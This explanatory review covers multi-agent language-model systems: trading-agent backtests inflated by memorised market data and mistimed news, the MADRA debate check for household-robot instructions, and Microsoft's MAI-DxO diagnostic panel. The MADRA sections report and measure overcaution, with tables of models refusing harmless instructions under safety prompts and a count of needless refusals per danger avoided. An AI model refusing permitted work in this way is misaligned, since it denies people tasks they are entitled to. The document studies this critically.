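A language model's training text may include what happened after the date of a simulated trade. If a backtest covers a period before the training cutoff, which is the developer's stated end date for that text, the model may have memorized which stocks went up, even if the prompt contains no later news.

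Wang tested models' recall of past stock movements by asking how particular stocks had moved over 20-day windows, without giving the models any data. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements and got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed good recall of 2022, with a correlation of 0.52, while the small Llama 3.2 3B showed almost none.

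Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise or fall by 10% over 20 days. A trader with no information earns nothing on average. A trader that gets the direction right 75% of the time earns an average of 5% per period (0.75 × 10% − 0.25 × 10%), and all of that profit disappears after the cutoff.

A model's memory of past markets could make debate between opposed agents look more useful than it is. If the bull, the bear and the judge are copies of a model that remembers a rally, the bull will find the right arguments and the judge will find them convincing. The log will look like a record of a good debate that reached the right answer. But the agents share this memory just as they would share an error, and it leads them to the right answer only because the test uses past market data.

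However, an agent doesn't necessarily use what it remembers. Wang ran the backtests both with real company names and with names, dates and price levels disguised. Across 43 pairs of runs, real names raised the return by 1.3 points, mostly because the agents held more stocks. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with the names than without them. So memory may have inflated the results of earlier backtests, but by an unknown amount. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may overlap with their models' training data.

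Mistimed news can do as much damage. If a company reports good earnings at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, a backtest that matches news to prices by date may let the agent buy at the 16:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought stocks after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. When news was matched to prices by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When it had to trade at the first opening price after the news was out, it lost 0.07% per trade.

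Xu and colleagues checked whether 18 studies of trading agents, including TradingAgents and FinCon, guarded against such problems. None fully dealt with the timing of information, the models' memory, the choice of stocks, trading costs or the selection of the final version. Of the ten studies with real market prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. The 18 studies aren't a random sample, and missing details don't prove the results wrong, but without those details readers can't rule out the simpler explanations.

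A July 2026 backtest by JPMorgan leaves similar questions open. *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (PYMNTS, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the bank's strategists built eight agents that moved money between investments as market conditions changed. All eight beat a standard portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and the bank's own rule-based model.

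Eight agents tested on the same history can all profit from the same memory or the same lean towards stocks, so their eight successes may not be strong evidence. The strategists warned that the simulations don't prove AI can consistently beat the market, and wrote that they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". PYMNTS doesn't describe any opposition between the agents.

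### Tests after the cutoff and in live markets

Wang's backtest for 2026 ran from January to November, entirely after the training cutoffs of three of the six models. An S&P 500 fund returned 12.1% over that period. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 6.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned 7.2% and Llama 3.2 3B lost 0.6%. Each model worked as a single agent, so these results are a baseline for systems that add an opposing agent.

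To separate skill from risk, Wang fitted each agent's daily returns above the rate on bills with the equation

return = *α* + *β* × market return + effects of company size, growth and momentum + noise

*β* measures how strongly the portfolio follows the market, and *α* (alpha) is the return left after allowing for the market and these styles of investing. Moving money into bills lowers *β* but earns no alpha. Over 91 runs in three market periods, no agent had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year.

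The agents also made a costly mistake in the backtest of the 2020 crash. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery. If two models would both sell in a crash, one of them may still argue for buying when told to, but it will have to persuade a judge that has the same tendency to sell.

In live tests, agents can't rely on memorised prices or on news published after the trade, because neither exists yet. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents trade cryptocurrencies and US stocks with pretend money at live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026. They compared single agents with teams in which a manager could consult specialists, including a critic. The table shows how the teams' results differed from the single agents', in percentage points.

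| Model | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.45 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +3.72 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.57 | +0.49 |
| Qwen3-Max | −4.39 | +2.85 |

Returns rose for three of the four models, but drawdown increased for all four, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. Adding agents evidently doesn't by itself make a system cautious, and whether it raises or lowers risk probably depends on the roles and instructions. GPT-5.4's team earned more although its manager hardly used the specialists, so its gain can't be credited to teamwork. Each set-up traded one account for one month, so any of the differences in return could be luck. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

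These teams had a manager who gathered information, rather than a bull and a bear who must disagree, but the same method would suit an opposed pair. Researchers could run the three-way comparison suggested for loan files on live prices, with several accounts for each set-up, and compare alphas and cash holdings. Xu and colleagues note that LiveTradeBench and DeepFund, two other tests with live data, leave out trading fees. They would need to add fees first, since the omission would overstate the returns of any system that trades often.

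Shared errors could easily arise in larger live systems. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a trading system in which managers from four families of agents delegate their research to assistants that run on the same few models. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 60% of the assistants' recorded turns. Bull and bear agents from different companies would gain little independence if the same assistant did the research for both.

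Some agents already trade with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts that traded a small group of cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users funded the accounts and could give their agents different strategies, but every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B. If that model misread news, agents with bold and cautious strategies could all have acted on the mistake at once.

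## Systems for medical diagnosis and robot planning

Excess caution is easier to measure in a household robot than in a trading agent. Testers can give the robot a mix of dangerous and harmless instructions, then count the dangerous ones it accepts and the harmless ones it refuses. They can assess diagnosis in a similar way, since a doctor who is too bold settles on the wrong disease and one who is too cautious orders unnecessary tests.

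### Agents that check a robot's instructions

*MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes a safety check for robots that take instructions in plain language. A language model may be able to explain what happens when bleach and ammonia are mixed and still tell a robot to mix them while cleaning. The usual remedy is a prompt that tells the model to consider safety, but this can make it refuse harmless tasks such as boiling water.

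In MADRA, several agents independently label an instruction safe or unsafe, list the hazards and give their reasons. None of them has an assigned side, so this is a consensus debate. A separate "critical agent" scores each response from 0 to 100 on its logic (weighted 0.3), coverage of the hazards (0.3), evidence (0.3) and clarity (0.1).

Suppose the instruction is to put a ceramic bowl in the microwave, and one agent objects that the bowl might have a metal rim. The critical agent might score this objection 70 for logic, 80 for hazards, 10 for evidence (nobody mentioned a rim) and 90 for clarity, giving an overall score of 57. An agent that calls the task safe might get 90, 70, 90 and 90, for an overall score of 84. The agents then read one another's responses, scores and criticisms, and answer again. They stop as soon as they all agree. If they still disagree after the last round, the majority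 decides.

The evidence score is a sensible response to a problem in the trading debates, where arguments for caution were hard to fault. An agent that claims without evidence that a wire is broken loses points, even if it reasons correctly from that claim. But the critical agent has no vote, so it affects the decision only when it changes how the other agents vote.

The agents agreed on 62% of instructions before any discussion, 77% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. During the first two rounds, they refused more of the dangerous instructions and fewer of the safe ones. Both changes were improvements, which the martingale model wouldn't predict, so the arguments or the scores probably carried some information. However, a unanimous answer ends the debate, so if all the agents overlook a hazard at the start, they skip the discussion that might have revealed it.

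Wang and colleagues also ran the debate without the critical agent. Refusal rates became erratic from round to round, and the agents tended to follow the majority, often to a wrong answer. The critical agent improved performance by about 5%, though the researchers don't specify on which measure. This is some evidence for having an agent check the quality of arguments, but not for opposed roles, because the critical agent doesn't argue for either answer.

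The paper concludes that the critical agent needs to be more capable than the debaters, but its results don't support this. One test used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen as debaters and varied which model served as the critical agent.

| Critical agent | Simulated home | Dangerous instructions refused | Safe instructions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | VirtualHome | 93.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | VirtualHome | 92.0% | 29.5% |
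| GPT-3.5 | AI2-THOR | 90.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AI2-THOR | 96.6% | 29.3% |

In VirtualHome, the older GPT-3.5 did better on safe instructions and about as well on dangerous ones. In AI2-THOR, GPT-4o-mini caught more dangers but refused far more harmless requests. Changing the critical agent therefore changed how cautious the whole system was, much as replacing a bank's judge might move its cut-off. Changing the scoring weights made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues put half the weight on covering the hazards, the system refused 95.6% of dangerous instructions and 6.5% of safe ones, compared with 95.1% and 6.8% under the usual weights.

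### Wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing

A robot that refuses every instruction will refuse all the dangerous ones, so a high refusal rate can only be judged alongside how often the robot refuses safe instructions. The next table gives both errors for six of the eight models that Wang and colleagues compared. The first figure in each cell is the share of dangerous instructions that the system allowed, and the second is the share of safe instructions that it refused.

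| Model | No safety prompt | One agent with a safety prompt | MADRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.7% / 1.5% | 19.3% / 45.6% | 7.9% / 28.2% |
| Qwen-Max | 44.4% / 0% | 11.1% / 36.4% | 6.6% / 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.7% / 0.5% | 9.3% / 33.6% | 9.3% / 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.6% / 0% | 9.9% / 31.5% | 8.8% / 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.8% / 0% | 8.2% / 20.1% | 7.6% / 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% / 0% | 7.1% / 23.8% | 3.2% / 15.3% |

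GPT-4o shows the problem most clearly. The safety prompt raised its refusal of dangerous instructions from 70% to 93% but barely changed its total number of mistakes. On 100 dangerous and 100 safe instructions, it would make about 30 mistakes without the prompt, all by allowing dangerous instructions. With the prompt it would make 31, allowing 7 dangerous instructions and refusing 24 safe ones. MADRA would make between 18 and 19.

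A stricter cut-off alone can only reduce one error by increasing the other. Compared with the safety prompt, MADRA lowered both errors on seven of the eight models, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo it lowered one and left the other unchanged. So it must be better than the prompted agent at distinguishing dangerous instructions from safe ones. The comparison with the unprompted model is less clear, because one error fell and the other rose, which greater caution could partly explain.

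Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous instructions are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 instructions in a household are dangerous, and GPT-4o's error rates match those in the table. Without a safety prompt, it allows 3 of the dangerous instructions and refuses no safe ones. With MADRA, it allows 0.3 dangerous instructions and refuses 151 safe ones, or about 57 needless refusals for each danger avoided. The single agent with a safety prompt makes about 103. If half of all instructions were dangerous, MADRA would make 0.6 needless refusals for each danger avoided.

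Preventing a house fire is worth 57 refusals, but preventing a broken glass probably isn't. Where the line falls again depends on the owner's attitude to risk, so no test of the robot can settle it. The real number would likely be lower than 57, because most household requests don't resemble dangerous ones as closely as those in the paper's new test set, SafeAware-VH. Its 400 safe instructions are deliberately similar to dangerous ones, such as microwaving a ceramic bowl instead of a metal one. A refusal is also less disruptive if the robot asks its owner to confirm.

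MADRA takes 10 to 15 seconds per decision, which suits a check before the robot starts but not one while it is moving. The agents also rely on a written description of the room. If that description omits the metal rim, the critical agent will lower the score of the agent that correctly warned of one, because the warning lacks evidence.

### Five doctors played by one model

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger", the devil's advocate, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. "Dr. Stewardship" suggests cheaper tests that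 would reveal as much and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little. "Dr. Checklist" checks that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent. After each discussion, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

None of these agents is strictly a reward agent or a risk agent. The challenger argues against whichever diagnosis is ahead, so it has no fixed bias for another agent to cancel. The challenger and the steward come closest to an opposed pair because they disagree about how much evidence to buy. This arrangement has a clear advantage over two agents arguing about a fixed loan file because a disagreement can lead to a blood test. The result comes from the patient's records and can contradict everyone on the panel.

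Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must request everything else. A separate language model with the full file reveals only what the diagnostician requests. If the file has no result for a test, this model makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Each visit costs $300, and the tests cost what a large US health system charges.

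Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to a Russian report on the study, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026), the panel running on GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the difficult cases, while physicians with access to reference works and the internet correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 more typical cases from emergency departments, the panel scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

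The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas in practice such difficult cases often go to specialists or a team. The comparison with GPT-5 alone is more useful for assessing opposition. The table combines Antipov's figures with costs from 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the same study.

| Diagnostician, difficult cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
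| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Panel, no budget | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Panel with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Panel with a tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

GPT-5 alone accounts for 43 points of the 47-percentage-point gap in accuracy between the panel and the physicians. The panel adds the other 4, or 13 more correct cases out of 304, and cuts the cost by about a third. The saving is more impressive than the accuracy gain, as it was in the 2025 tests with OpenAI's o3 model, where the fall in cost was statistically significant but the rise in accuracy (from 78.6% to 81.9%) wasn't.

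The last three rows also allow an estimate of what caution costs. Moving from the tighter budget to the looser one costs $938 more per case and solves another 1.3% of cases, or about $72,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. Removing the budget costs about $139,000 for each further one. These estimates are very rough because they rest on differences of four and seven cases. Still, they make it clear that setting the budget involves a choice, which is not clear from the offsets in a pair of role prompts.

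### How much the challenger contributes

The main results compare the whole panel with a bare model, so they have the same weakness as the TradingAgents results and can't separate the challenger's effect from those of the other four roles. The budget setting comes closest to isolating one kind of pressure, but it adds a cost tracker to a panel that already includes the steward. It therefore measures the effect of giving cost more weight, and the steward's own contribution remains unknown.

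Nori and colleagues base their case for the challenger on transcripts of cases where the panel and o3 working alone disagreed. They found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, while o3 seemed to stick to its first impression. They credit both the challenger and Dr. Hypothesis. In the example they describe at length, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But Dr. Hypothesis first raised the possibility of a poison in the hospital, without needing the challenger.

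字母榜 describes a case from the newer study in which a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 focused on the nerves and attributed the symptoms to a combination of factors. The panel connected the patient's bleeding gums with a past gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy. A challenger should notice a symptom like this that the first explanation leaves out, but a single agent told to account for every symptom might have noticed it too.

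The bare model had no such help. In the 2025 tests, its prompt included instructions for ordering tests and asking questions, and for doing enough of both, but did not mention cost. Unsurprisingly, it spent more than a panel with a member devoted to saving money. A fairer comparison would be with a single agent instructed to keep three hypotheses, look for contrary evidence and avoid waste. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers, after all, became better calibrated by listing reasons on both sides without anyone to argue with.

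Results for the newer GPT-5.5 add to this doubt. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that it scored 72% on the difficult cases without the panel and nearly 87% with it. This 15-point gain is weaker support for the panel than it appears, because GPT-5.5 alone scored 7 points lower than the older GPT-5. The short prompt may have suited GPT-5.5 badly, in which case almost any better instructions would have recovered some of the loss.

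The panel made little difference on the emergency cases. GPT-5 gained almost nothing in accuracy or cost, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel. Microsoft's researchers say that gains shrink as models approach the maximum possible score. That is reasonable, but an 85% score still leaves about 49 of the 325 patients with a wrong diagnosis. Either all five roles made the same mistakes, or these cases seldom involved the premature conclusions that a challenger can correct. Similarly, in the human experiments on second guesses, a disagreeing perspective helped on difficult questions but not on easy ones.

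Rerunning the same cases with one role removed at a time would answer most of this, although 304 cases may be too few. Suppose that removing the challenger changed whether the panel was right in 20 cases. The full panel would have to be right in at least 15 of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.04). That would be a net gain of ten cases, compared with the 13 by which the full panel beat GPT-5 alone. A smaller but real contribution from the challenger could go undetected.

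A larger gap is that every patient in the difficult set was ill. As Nori and colleagues point out, this meant they couldn't measure false positives, or healthy people whom the system would diagnose with a disease. The equivalent for Wang and colleagues would have been to test their robots only on dangerous instructions. A challenger that keeps finding another disease to rule out may do well on difficult cases but badly with patients who mostly have colds, where the steward's vetoes might matter much more.

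Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, should include such patients. Those who agree will talk to MAI-DxO in addition to getting their usual care. The researchers will then compare its recommendations with those of the doctors, whose decisions include whether a patient can safely go home.
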